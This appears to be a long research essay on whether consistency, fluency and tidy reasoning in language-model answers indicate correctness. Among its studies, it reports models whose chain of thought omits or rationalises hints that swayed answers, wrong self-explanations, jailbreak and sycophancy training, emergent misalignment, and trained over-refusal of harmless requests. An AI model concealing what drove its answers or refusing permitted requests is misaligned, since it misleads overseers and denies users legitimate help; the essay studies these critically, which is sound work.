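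This is doubtful evidence about coherence. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model is almost perfect, but it counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance. A rock would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors, replied that having RobertM's imaginary model would be a much better position to be in, and that simple, measurable definitions are more useful than thought experiments for predicting future systems. A commenter who appears to be another of the paper's authors agreed that some of the writing, especially in the accompanying blog post, overstated what the results imply for alignment.

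RobertM is right about the word, but Sohl-Dickstein has a point about the measurement. It is useful to know whether errors are random, because averaging reduces random errors. In the worked example, averaging four answers from the better model would cut its variance to a quarter and its variance share from 43% to 16%. Hägele and colleagues saw the same effect when they averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini. But the variance share doesn't show whether a model's answers contradict one another or whether its choices fit one ranking. A model with a firmly implanted false belief, like those Slocum and colleagues created, would have a low variance share on questions about that belief.

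The two studies therefore conflict less than their main results suggest. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues had models pick a letter without reasoning first, and many of the choices were easy. Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models were steadier on easy questions. The unsteadiness they found was on hard questions with long reasoning, which *Utility Engineering* hardly tests.

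### Persistence within a chat

A tone, persona or opinion that persists throughout a conversation needs no special explanation, because the software gives the model its earlier replies again at every turn. Models can also pick up a pattern from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters, and a long chat contains dozens of examples of the model's own writing.

Suppose a model starts a chat in either a playful or a solemn tone, with equal probability, and then repeats the tone of its previous reply 95% of the time. In 37.7% of chats, the first 20 replies will all have the same tone, and in most of the others the tone will change only once or twice. To the user, this looks like a stable character that nobody designed. In a sense the character emerged in the interaction, since it wasn't fixed beforehand. But it lasts only as long as the transcript. Without the transcript,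 the model is again equally likely to start in either tone, so two new sessions will start in the same tone only half the time.

Experiments support the idea that earlier replies act as an anchor. Gemma 3, for example, gave in to opposing advice far less often when Kumaran and colleagues let it see its first answer. To find out whether a chat has produced anything beyond this, a researcher can compare four continuations of it:

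| Who continues the chat | What it receives | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, in the original session | The transcript | The behaviour to explain |
| The same model, in a new session | The same transcript | Whether anything outside the text matters |
| A different model | The same transcript | Whether the text alone is enough |
| The same model, in a new session | No transcript | Whether the behaviour was there from the start |

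The researcher has to run each continuation many times to compare the differences with the rerun baseline. The new session should receive the transcript as separate turns, with the model's replies marked as its own, because one block of quoted text would be a different input.

If a researcher uses an API and sends the complete input each time, the first two rows are the same experiment, and their results should differ only by rerun noise. In a chat product, the results might also differ because of a memory feature, instructions the user can't see, or a new version of the model. A researcher would have to rule these out before suggesting that the original session had developed something of its own.

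If a different model carries on the persona in the third row, the text is enough to produce it. If it doesn't, the persona depends on the original model as well as the text, which would fit Ko and Geiping's finding that models talking to themselves settle into behaviour characteristic of each model. That still wouldn't show that anything had accumulated outside the transcript, because the original model could pick up the persona again from the same text, as in the second row.

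A model can repeat "resonance" in every reply and still contradict itself as often as before, so persistence doesn't show that coherence is growing. To test for growth, a researcher could save a chat after 5, 20 and 50 turns and make many copies of each saved version. Each copy would get only one question, on a subject the chat hasn't touched, so that no answer could influence another. For example, some copies could be asked whether a claim is true and others whether its negation is true. If coherence builds up, copies of the later versions should contradict each other less often.

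They should also become rarer than in copies where unrelated text of the same length replaces the chat. Mazeika and colleagues ran a similar control, placing their preference questions after increasing amounts of software code and bug reports. They tracked seven outcomes over ten stages and describe the drift as minimal, with slopes between −0.06 and 0.07 for GPT-4o-mini. If those slopes are per stage, the largest adds up to about 0.6 over the ten stages, a tenth of the utilities' range of −3 to 3. Preferences stayed fairly steady after irrelevant text, but the test contained no conversation, so it can't show whether conversation makes them more coherent.

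## Does consistency show that an answer is right?

Inconsistency is evidence of error, and simple arithmetic shows how much. If a question has exactly one right answer and two runs give conflicting answers, at most one of them is right. If the runs agree, both may be right. With a disagreement rate of D, an average pair of runs therefore contains at most 2(1 − D) + D = 2 − D right answers, which limits the accuracy A of a single run:

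A ≤ 1 − D/2

If a model's answers conflict in 20% of pairs, it can be right at most 90% of the time. This limit can be calculated without an answer key. It also applies to the average accuracy across two wordings of a question or two different models.

Accuracy has a tighter upper limit when the runs are independent and the prompt is unchanged. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, two runs are both right with probability p², so they agree at least that often. Averaging over questions gives A ≤ √(1 − D). For the model whose three answers had probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, two runs disagree 46% of the time. The earlier limit on its accuracy is 0.77 and the tighter one is 0.73. Its accuracy can actually reach only 0.70, and does so if its most likely answer is the right one.

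A model that always gives the same answer to a question could have any accuracy from 0 to 100%. If a model's mistakes scatter over many answers, a repeated answer is probably right, but if its mistakes repeat as reliably as its right answers, repetition doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### What a majority vote adds

A common way to use repeated runs is to take the most frequent answer. On a yes-or-no question, the majority of three independent runs is right with probability

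p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each run of a model is independently right with probability p. A majority vote of three runs is right with probability 0.648 at p = 0.6 and 0.352 at p = 0.4. With fifteen runs, the probabilities are 0.787 and 0.213. Voting increases the chance of getting the answer a model is most likely to give, whether or not that answer is right.

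Voting can therefore increase consistency without improving accuracy. Suppose a single run has a 60% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 40% chance on the other half. The model's overall accuracy is 50% with or without voting, but two single runs agree 52% of the time, while two fifteen-run votes agree 66% of the time.

Voting works better when there are many possible wrong answers. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and three wrong ones have 20% each, a large enough vote will nearly always pick the right one, even though most single runs are wrong.

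### Measuring the spread of meanings

One can use the spread of answers as a warning instead of choosing one of them. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents a measure for this. It is meant to detect "confabulations", which the paper defines as claims that are wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with the random seed. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

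Their method samples ten answers and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each follows from the other, as judged by a language model. With P(c) for the probability of group c,

semantic entropy = −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c)

The full version calculates P(c) from the token probabilities. A simpler version uses each group's share of the samples and works about as well. Ten answers that split into groups of 7, 2 and 1 have a semantic entropy of 0.80. It would be 0 if they all meant the same thing and 2.30 if they all meant different things.

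Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over six models and five sets of questions. Entropy calculated from exact wordings scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698. Semantic entropy is clearly useful, but it ranks about one pair in five incorrectly. The models tested, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, are also old now.

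Some of the method's mistakes come from how it groups answers. One model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. These answers don't conflict, but the full date implies the year and the year doesn't imply the full date, so the method treated them as different answers and flagged a probable confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge a more basic limitation, that the method can't detect a misconception a model has learned and repeats every time.

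### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these errors. They call an error self-consistent if the model's temperature-zero answer is wrong and fifteen further samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same thing. This test is strict, since a wrong answer that the model gives in 95% of samples would pass it less than half the time.

They counted self-consistent errors in nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models on trivia and science questions. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Asking a question repeatedly therefore exposes a smaller share of a larger model's errors, at least on short factual questions. Hägele and colleagues similarly found that variance made up less of the error in larger models on easy exam questions.

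Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues fairly treat this as a failure of the method, but the result follows almost entirely from their definition of these errors. When all samples agree, the entropy is zero, the lowest possible value, so a wrong answer can't have higher entropy than a right one. The AUROC can exceed 0.5 only through small differences in how the two sets of samples are drawn or grouped.

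Tan and colleagues also trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for science questions. Its AUROC was 0.92 on varying errors and 0.79 on self-consistent ones. The activations therefore contain some sign of self-consistent errors that the answers don't reveal, though it is weaker than the sign of varying errors. They then had a second model read the same answers and trained another probe on its activations. Combining the two probes raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to 0.87.

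Part of that gain may come from the second model containing more knowledge. When Qwen2.5 72B checked the answers of the smaller Qwen2.5 7B, the best combination used none of the smaller model's activations. But a 3-billion-parameter Llama model also improved detection by about 2 points, so a different model can help without being larger.

### Asking other models

The second probe relies on different models making different mistakes. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) seems to show the opposite. It compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the wrong options would match 33% of the time.

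The two findings are compatible because the 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose a second model is wrong on 30% of the questions where the first model makes a self-consistent error, gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, and repeats it in every sample in half of the cases where the answers match. The overlap by Tan and colleagues' definition is then 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 9%. Open questions also allow many more wrong answers than a multiple-choice test does.

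Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, because good models that agree on the right answer will be counted as sharing an error if the key is wrong. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would choose the same one more often than the one third of the time expected by chance. But tempting options are still a problem for anyone who relies on agreement, whatever makes them tempting.

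To see how much shared errors matter, suppose two models are each right with probability r, and one being wrong doesn't make the other more likely to be wrong. When both are wrong, they give the same answer with probability c. If the two models agree, the probability that they are right is

r² / ( r² + (1 − r)²c )

If two models are each right half the time, the chance that an answer they agree on is right depends on c, the chance that they give the same answer when both are wrong. It is 75% if c is one third, 62.5% if c is 0.6, and 50% if c is 1. When c is 1, agreement adds nothing. Agreement can also mean less when models tend to fail on the same questions.

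*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and the paper attributes the vote's poor result to these shared errors. They probably contributed, but giving weak models the same vote as strong ones can make the majority less accurate than the best model even when errors are independent. The paper also says that the models collectively "know" the answer, because at least one was right on 98.4% of questions. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because if the questions have four options, at least one of fifteen random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

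Disagreement between models can still be a useful warning. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, start with the usual measure, one minus the average similarity between a model's own answers. They then calculate a "total uncertainty", one minus the average similarity between that model's answers and those of a small group of models. The difference between the two is their estimate of how much the answer depends on the choice of model.

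Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and its similarity to the group's answers is 0.3. Its self-disagreement is 0, but its total uncertainty is 0.7. Hamidieh and colleagues describe the total as self-disagreement plus the extra disagreement between models. Self-disagreement cancels out because the extra disagreement is what remains after subtracting it, so the total measures how far the model's answers are from the group's.

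They tested this with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten kinds of task. With the same number of samples, total uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones better than self-disagreement alone. It helped most where a model's own answers hardly varied, and on tasks with a single right answer. But it can't detect an error that the whole group shares, and it wrongly flags a right answer when the other models are wrong. The group should therefore consist of models with similar ability and different training, as in this experiment.

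### Do claims that support each other tend to be true?

So far, agreement has meant giving the same answer twice. Philosophers ask more broadly about different claims that fit together, such as the parts of a witness's story. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with other beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, modern coherentists don't usually claim that this fit makes the belief true.

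A simple measure of mutual support, associated with the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji, compares the probability that all the claims are true with what it would be if they were independent:

P(A and B and C) / ( P(A) × P(B) × P(C) )

A value of 1 means no mutual support on balance, and higher values mean more. If the probabilities of the individual claims stay fixed, a higher value means, by definition, that the whole set is more likely to be true. If those probabilities differ, it may not. For example, two independent claims that are each 90% likely have a ratio of 1 and are both true 81% of the time. Two claims that are each 10% likely and are always true or false together have a ratio of 10, but are both true only 10% of the time.

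It would be fairer to compare stories that start out equally likely and see what happens when witnesses report them. Philosophers including Luc Bovens, Stephan Hartmann and Erik Olsson have studied whether the more coherent story then becomes more likely to be true. A small example shows that it doesn't always.

Three witnesses each report on one claim, without influencing each other. A witness always confirms a true claim and confirms a false one with probability x. Before anyone reports, each of the two stories below has a 10% chance of being entirely true, and its claims are equally likely to be false.

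| | Story 1 | Story 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How the story can be wrong | One claim false (10%) or all three false (80%) | Exactly two claims false (90%) |
| Mutual support | 21.6 | 1.6 |
| Chance it is entirely true after three confirmations, x = 0.05 | 95.1% | 97.8% |
| Chance it is entirely true after three confirmations, x = 0.5 | 40% | 31% |

Story 1 is far more coherent by this measure, but with careful witnesses it is slightly less likely to be true than story 2. One mistaken witness can be enough to confirm story 1 wrongly, whereas wrongly confirming story 2 takes two mistakes. With careless witnesses, story 1 is more likely to be true, because single mistakes are common and, when story 1 is false, wrongly confirming it usually takes three. The claims and their initial probabilities are the same in both rows, so no measure of coherence based on these alone can always pick the story that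 is more likely to be true.

Agreement between witnesses is evidence about their reliability only if they are independent. With that condition, a defender of coherence can reasonably appeal to agreement when we don't know how reliable the witnesses are. If two strangers separately write down the same ten-digit phone number, they are almost certainly not guessing. But if one copied the number from the other, the match is no evidence that it is right. Repeated runs of one model are closer to asking the same stranger twice, because any false belief from training affects every run, even though the random draws are independent.

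### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can also train for consistency directly. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answers to plain questions, then trained it to give the same answers when the prompt also included a line in which the user favours a wrong option. A variant instead trains the model's activations on the altered prompt to match those on the plain question.

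After training on answers, Google's Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong option 79.5% of the time, up from 67.8%, and its accuracy on ordinary exam questions rose from 81.4% to 82.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided the wrong option more often too, improving from 86.0% to 89.2%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90.3% to 89.1%.

These are real gains in resisting bad suggestions, but the users in the test always suggested a wrong answer, so a model that ignored every suggestion would also do well. Irpan and colleagues recognise that their models might learn to ignore too much. They saw some sign of overreaction in a related experiment, where they trained Gemini to refuse disguised harmful requests. The success rate of one set of attacks fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the share of harmless, suspicious-looking requests that Gemini answered in one test also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%.

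The method also assumes that the original behaviour is good. If the model answers the plain question wrongly, training teaches it to give the same wrong answer to other versions of the question. Irpan and colleagues point out that consistency training could make a model consistently unsafe, and say they kept only prompts on which its behaviour was already safe. A developer couldn't filter out mistakes this way on questions whose answers nobody knows.

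Another approach is to train the model on its own majority answer. Hejabi and colleagues put each question in several wordings and used the majority answer as the training label, skipping questions without a clear majority. They also trained the model to respond to wordings it was less confident on more as it did to those it was confident on. Agreement between wordings rose by about 12% on average, and performance improved on 9 of 11 datasets. Choi's consistency training, by contrast, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in mathematics.

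Even when majority training improves accuracy, it can make the remaining errors harder to find. For example, a model might have a 60% chance of being right on each of 70 yes-or-no questions and a 40% chance on each of another 30. Its average accuracy is 54%, and two runs agree only 52% of the time, so anyone who reruns it will see that it is unreliable. If training makes it always give the answer it used to give more often, accuracy rises to 70% and agreement to 100%. But it now gives the same 30 wrong answers every time, so rerunning it no longer reveals that it is unreliable on those questions.

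Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, trained for coherence between the answers to different questions. Their method labels a set of claims as true or false without an answer key. It looks for labels with a high score on

U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

Mutual predictability measures how well a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others, and α sets its weight in the score. The search starts with a few random labels, then adds or revises them one at a time, resolving contradictions as it goes. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally one that lowers it, which helps it avoid getting stuck in a local optimum. The model then trains on the finished labels.

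Training on these labels gave an accuracy of 77.0% at checking solutions to school mathematics problems and 90.9% on common misconceptions, close to the 78.1% and 92.0% from training on correct labels. At choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, accuracy was 68.0%, compared with 65.5% from training on human labels.

These results depend in large part on what the pretrained model already knows, so they don't show that coherence alone leads to truth. One rule in the method is that "A is more harmless than B" and "B is more harmless than A" can't both be true. Labels can satisfy this rule whether they rank honesty above lying or lying above honesty. The method picks the right set because the pretrained model assigns it a higher probability. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this explanation, in which the pretrained model's probabilities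 keep the labels from fitting noise.

Wen and colleagues confirmed this limit with a task designed to make their method fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and didn't give the model this rule. The method did no better than guessing, because the rule was unrelated to what the model had learned about good poems. They also found that people's answers can be consistent without being accurate. When human annotators judged which of two blog posts a man had written, their labels contained no contradictions but were right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The unsupervised method was right about 80% of the time.

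A set of labels can also be coherent but about the wrong thing, which is more worrying. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods of this kind, including one related to Wen and colleagues' search that needs less computation. One dataset contained political statements that were either true or false and leaned either left or right, with no link between the two. When the prompt asked which statements were true, most of the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Labels for political leaning are also easy to predict from one another, so a developer without an answer key might not notice the mistake. Combining the predictions of several methods, or adding training on easy questions with known answers, helped only in some cases.

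## Does fluent, orderly text show sound reasoning?

Someone with only one answer has to judge it by the text alone. Researchers usually measure textual coherence by asking another language model to score it. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, used such a score to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples starts to give harmful answers on other subjects. They trained a model on risky financial advice and asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each. GPT-4o-mini then rated every answer from 0 to 100, once for alignment with human values and once for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excluded gibberish, which would only show that the training had damaged the model.

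For this purpose, the coherence score must not depend on whether the answer is true. The judge's instructions allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100, but they also describe a 100-point answer as one without hallucinations. These instructions conflict when an answer contains an invented fact, which is both incorrect and a hallucination. Changing a single fact in an answer and comparing the two scores could show which instruction the judge follows.

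Fluent text is weak evidence of a right answer when wrong answers are usually fluent too. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and 98% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones read well. If an answer reads well, the odds that it is right are multiplied by 0.98/0.95, which raises the probability only from 80% to 80.5%. A garbled answer is still a useful warning, because it multiplies the odds by 0.02/0.05 and lowers the probability to 62%.

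### Defining a concept and using it

A clear definition seems like better evidence than fluency, because people who can define a concept can usually apply it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that this works for people because human misunderstandings are few and predictable. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get the definition and every haiku wrong in the same way. An exam can therefore test a person's understanding with a handful of questions. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways no person would, it may pass the same exam without being able to use the concept. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the legend.

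"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. The models had to define each concept, then say whether given examples fit it, produce their own examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in it, and then recognized that its own words didn't rhyme.

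The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When they got a definition right, they still failed 40% of the generating tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. Their "potemkin rate" for classifying examples was 0.55, but Mancoridis and colleagues calculated this by doubling the error rate so that guessing would score 1. The models misclassified about 27% of the examples.

These are high error rates for concepts the models had just defined. But the argument also requires that people who can define a concept do much better, and the study gives no human scores on the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues rely instead on examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make. The examples are convincing for rhymes, but less so for psychological biases, where the models had to classify posts from a Reddit forum. Someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy may well disagree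 with an expert about whether a stranger's messy post contains it.

Mancoridis and colleagues also conclude that models have conflicting notions of the same concept. They asked models to produce an example or a non-example, then asked in a separate query whether it fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 2%. Yet DeepSeek-R1 failed 39% of the generating tasks and 52% of the editing tasks in the main test. Its mistakes look more like a stable misunderstanding than conflicting notions, and asking it to check its own examples would reveal few of them. These models are now old, so the rates may be much lower today.

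### A good result with a wrong explanation

A model's explanation of its own success may also be wrong. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 tune two kinds of system and explain each change, and used GPT-5.2 to validate the results. In one task, the model chose settings for a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, to make the compiled code run faster. In the other, it adjusted the training of a small neural network that classifies images. An explanation counted as correct if the measurement it referred to changed as predicted.

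| | Compiler settings | Neural network training |
|---|---|---|
| The change improved the result | 72% | 60% |
| The explanation matched the measurements | 41% | 90% |

In one compiler test, the model recommended a change that was supposed to reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the cache miss rate did not change. In the neural network task, the model correctly identified a switch of training method as the cause of unstable training, but its remedy increased the network's error by 52%.

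Chacón Sartori calls this a paradox because the model acted better than it explained in one task, while the reverse was true in the other. He suggests that the difference depends on how much of the system the model can observe. A compiler's effects on the processor are mostly hidden, so the model relies on rules of thumb that work for reasons it can't see. In neural network training, the relevant measurements are visible, but knowing what is wrong doesn't determine the best remedy.

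This is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The tasks also differed in the number of available changes and in how much good advice the model is likely to have read about them, and Chacón Sartori acknowledges that he didn't vary observability on its own. The neural network figures seem to come from only ten successive attempts, which would make them six and nine out of ten. If the difference rests on three attempts, all three would go the same way by chance one time in four. The 72% figure isn't settled either, because in a further test that varied how much history the model saw, the model's compiler changes succeeded at most 33% of the time on average.

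The paper also claims that coherence and correct explanation can be inversely related. But Chacón Sartori didn't measure coherence, and treated it as constant because every explanation had to follow the same structured format. Without variation in coherence, the experiment can't show how it relates to correct explanation. It does provide clear examples of a tidy explanation that gets the cause wrong, and of a correct diagnosis paired with a bad decision.

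### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Many models now write step-by-step text, called a chain of thought, before answering. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Faithfulness is different from soundness. A judge who decides a case by instinct can still write a valid argument for the decision, and a confused student can accurately report bad reasoning.

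One way to detect unfaithful reasoning is to ask opposite questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. When they asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of these, it argued that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents. Each argument might seem sound on its own, but together they show that the model wasn't applying the same rule to both questions.

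Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 leading models of the time and one untuned model on 4,834 such pairs of questions, with ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions and the errors matched the model's general leaning towards yes or no on that kind of question. The rate, which leaves out milder cases, was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. Models sometimes cited different release dates for the same film, depending on which answer the date had to support.

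The obvious interpretation is that the model leans towards an answer and then finds reasons for it. Arcuschin and colleagues favour this, partly because they could detect some of this leaning in the activations before the reasoning began. But they acknowledge that the wording of a question might instead affect which facts the model recalls, and those facts might determine the answer. In that case the reasoning would be faithful but based on unreliable memory.

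Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied when a model's answer becomes fixed during its chain of thought. They tried to predict the final answer from the beginning of the chain in three ways. A probe read the model's activations, a prompt made the model answer immediately, and a second language model read the text and identified which answer, if any, it had reached. On the general knowledge exam MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, long before the second model could identify the answer from the text. On the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

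Boppana and colleagues measured this by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose as the text went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond, where zero means they rose together. The contrast between the benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227, so some of the reasoning on hard questions may not be needed to reach the answer. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident cut up to 80% of the text on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy.

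Boppana and colleagues call the unnecessary text "performative", which is a bit harsh, since someone who remembers an answer and then checks it isn't pretending to reason. They also found that backtracking and other changes of direction occurred almost only in responses where the probe's reading shifted a lot, so some of the text does track real uncertainty. But for an easy question, a long derivation is poor evidence that the model derived the answer.

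### Reasons that the model leaves out

A chain of thought can also omit something that influenced the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong option. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that option, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. When a model switched to the hinted option, Young checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint, once with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge and once with keyword rules backed by a panel of three other models. The table shows how often each method found an acknowledgement.

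| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Overall, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% or 82.6% of cases, depending on the method. The two methods also rank the hints differently. Models acknowledged the professor's opinion more often than any other hint by one method, but second least often by the other. This is probably because the keyword rules count any mention of the professor, whereas the Sonnet judge had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. A model may mention the professor, dismiss the opinion and then follow it anyway.

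Young also compared only one run without a hint to one run with it, so the results don't show how often answers change when the same question is simply run again. This matters most when the hint was the model's own earlier answer, which counted as influential in only 650 of 5,976 runs. If 15% of answers changed on a rerun without a hint, and a third of those changes landed on the hinted option, random variation would account for about 300 of the 650 cases. In those cases the hint would not have caused the change, so the reasoning would be accurate without mentioning it.

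The difference between the reasoning and the final answer is harder to dismiss. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. In a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), 55.4% of influenced cases acknowledged the hint in the reasoning but not in the answer. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that answers to multiple-choice questions are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will often miss what influenced it.

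Sometimes a model's reasoning contains the right judgement but its answer doesn't reflect it. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) describes tests with questions that lack necessary information. For most reasoning models, the possibility that the question was unsolvable appeared early in the reasoning, but the models then went back over the question at length and rarely declined to answer.

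### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Whether a model's reasoning is sound can also depend on what the test requires it to write. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy collapsed beyond a certain difficulty, and near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. The researchers saw this as a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

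Alex Lawsen objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test was partly at fault. Another of its puzzles involved ferrying pairs of people across a river. Six or more pairs can't get across under the rules in a boat that holds three, so every attempt at those versions counted as a failure. The Tower of Hanoi can be solved with any number of disks, but n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves, models could write one.

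The scoring also exaggerates the collapse, as it did with GPT-3's arithmetic. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently, its chance of producing a perfect list of moves falls from 88% for seven disks to 36% for ten and 2% for twelve, even though its accuracy per move stays the same.

Lawsen's objections explain only part of the result. A list for ten disks has only 1,023 moves, so length limits can't explain every failure. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model may have memorised it. When the Apple team put the solution method in the prompt, the models barely improved. This suggests that they have difficulty carrying out a long procedure without mistakes, a real limitation that most people share. It is much weaker evidence that the models can't work out how to solve the puzzle.

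### How readers respond

Fluency is poor evidence of sound reasoning, but this does little harm if readers know it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* that people instead mistake fluency for a sign that an answer is well founded, though their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure this.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to express the model's own level of confidence, people's estimates improved. The models are old, but the finding is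 mainly about readers, who have probably changed less.

Language models may be no better as readers. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), models responded to whether a source sounded methodical, but treated impossible statistics almost the same as valid ones. Letting the models reason first didn't help. Many studies use a model as judge, and a judge that rewards a scientific tone could make fluent answers look more accurate than they are.

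### What can justify trust in one answer?

None of this shows that models can't reason well. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as a step change in solving text-based problems whose answers can be verified automatically, and cites gold-medal-level results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But a reader can't infer from a strong record that a particular proof is sound.

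In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its models. A computer has checked some of the proofs, while others may contain errors. For this kind of check, someone writes the theorem and proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program verifies that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. The result doesn't depend on how elegant the prose is or whether the text reflects how the model found the proof, because a proof can be valid even if it began as a lucky guess.

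In the earlier example, a model was right 80% of the time, and fluent text raised the probability that an answer was right to 80.5%. Suppose instead that half of the right proofs and one in 10,000 of the wrong ones pass a machine check. Passing multiplies the odds that a proof is right by 5,000, raising the probability from 80% to 99.995%. Failing is much weaker evidence that a proof is wrong, because many sound proofs are hard to formalise.

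A person still has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the claim in the manuscript. If a definition accidentally describes something that can't exist, such as an even prime greater than 2, the computer will accept any statement about all such things. Comparing the theorem with the claim requires someone who knows the subject, but it is easier than checking the whole proof because the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter.

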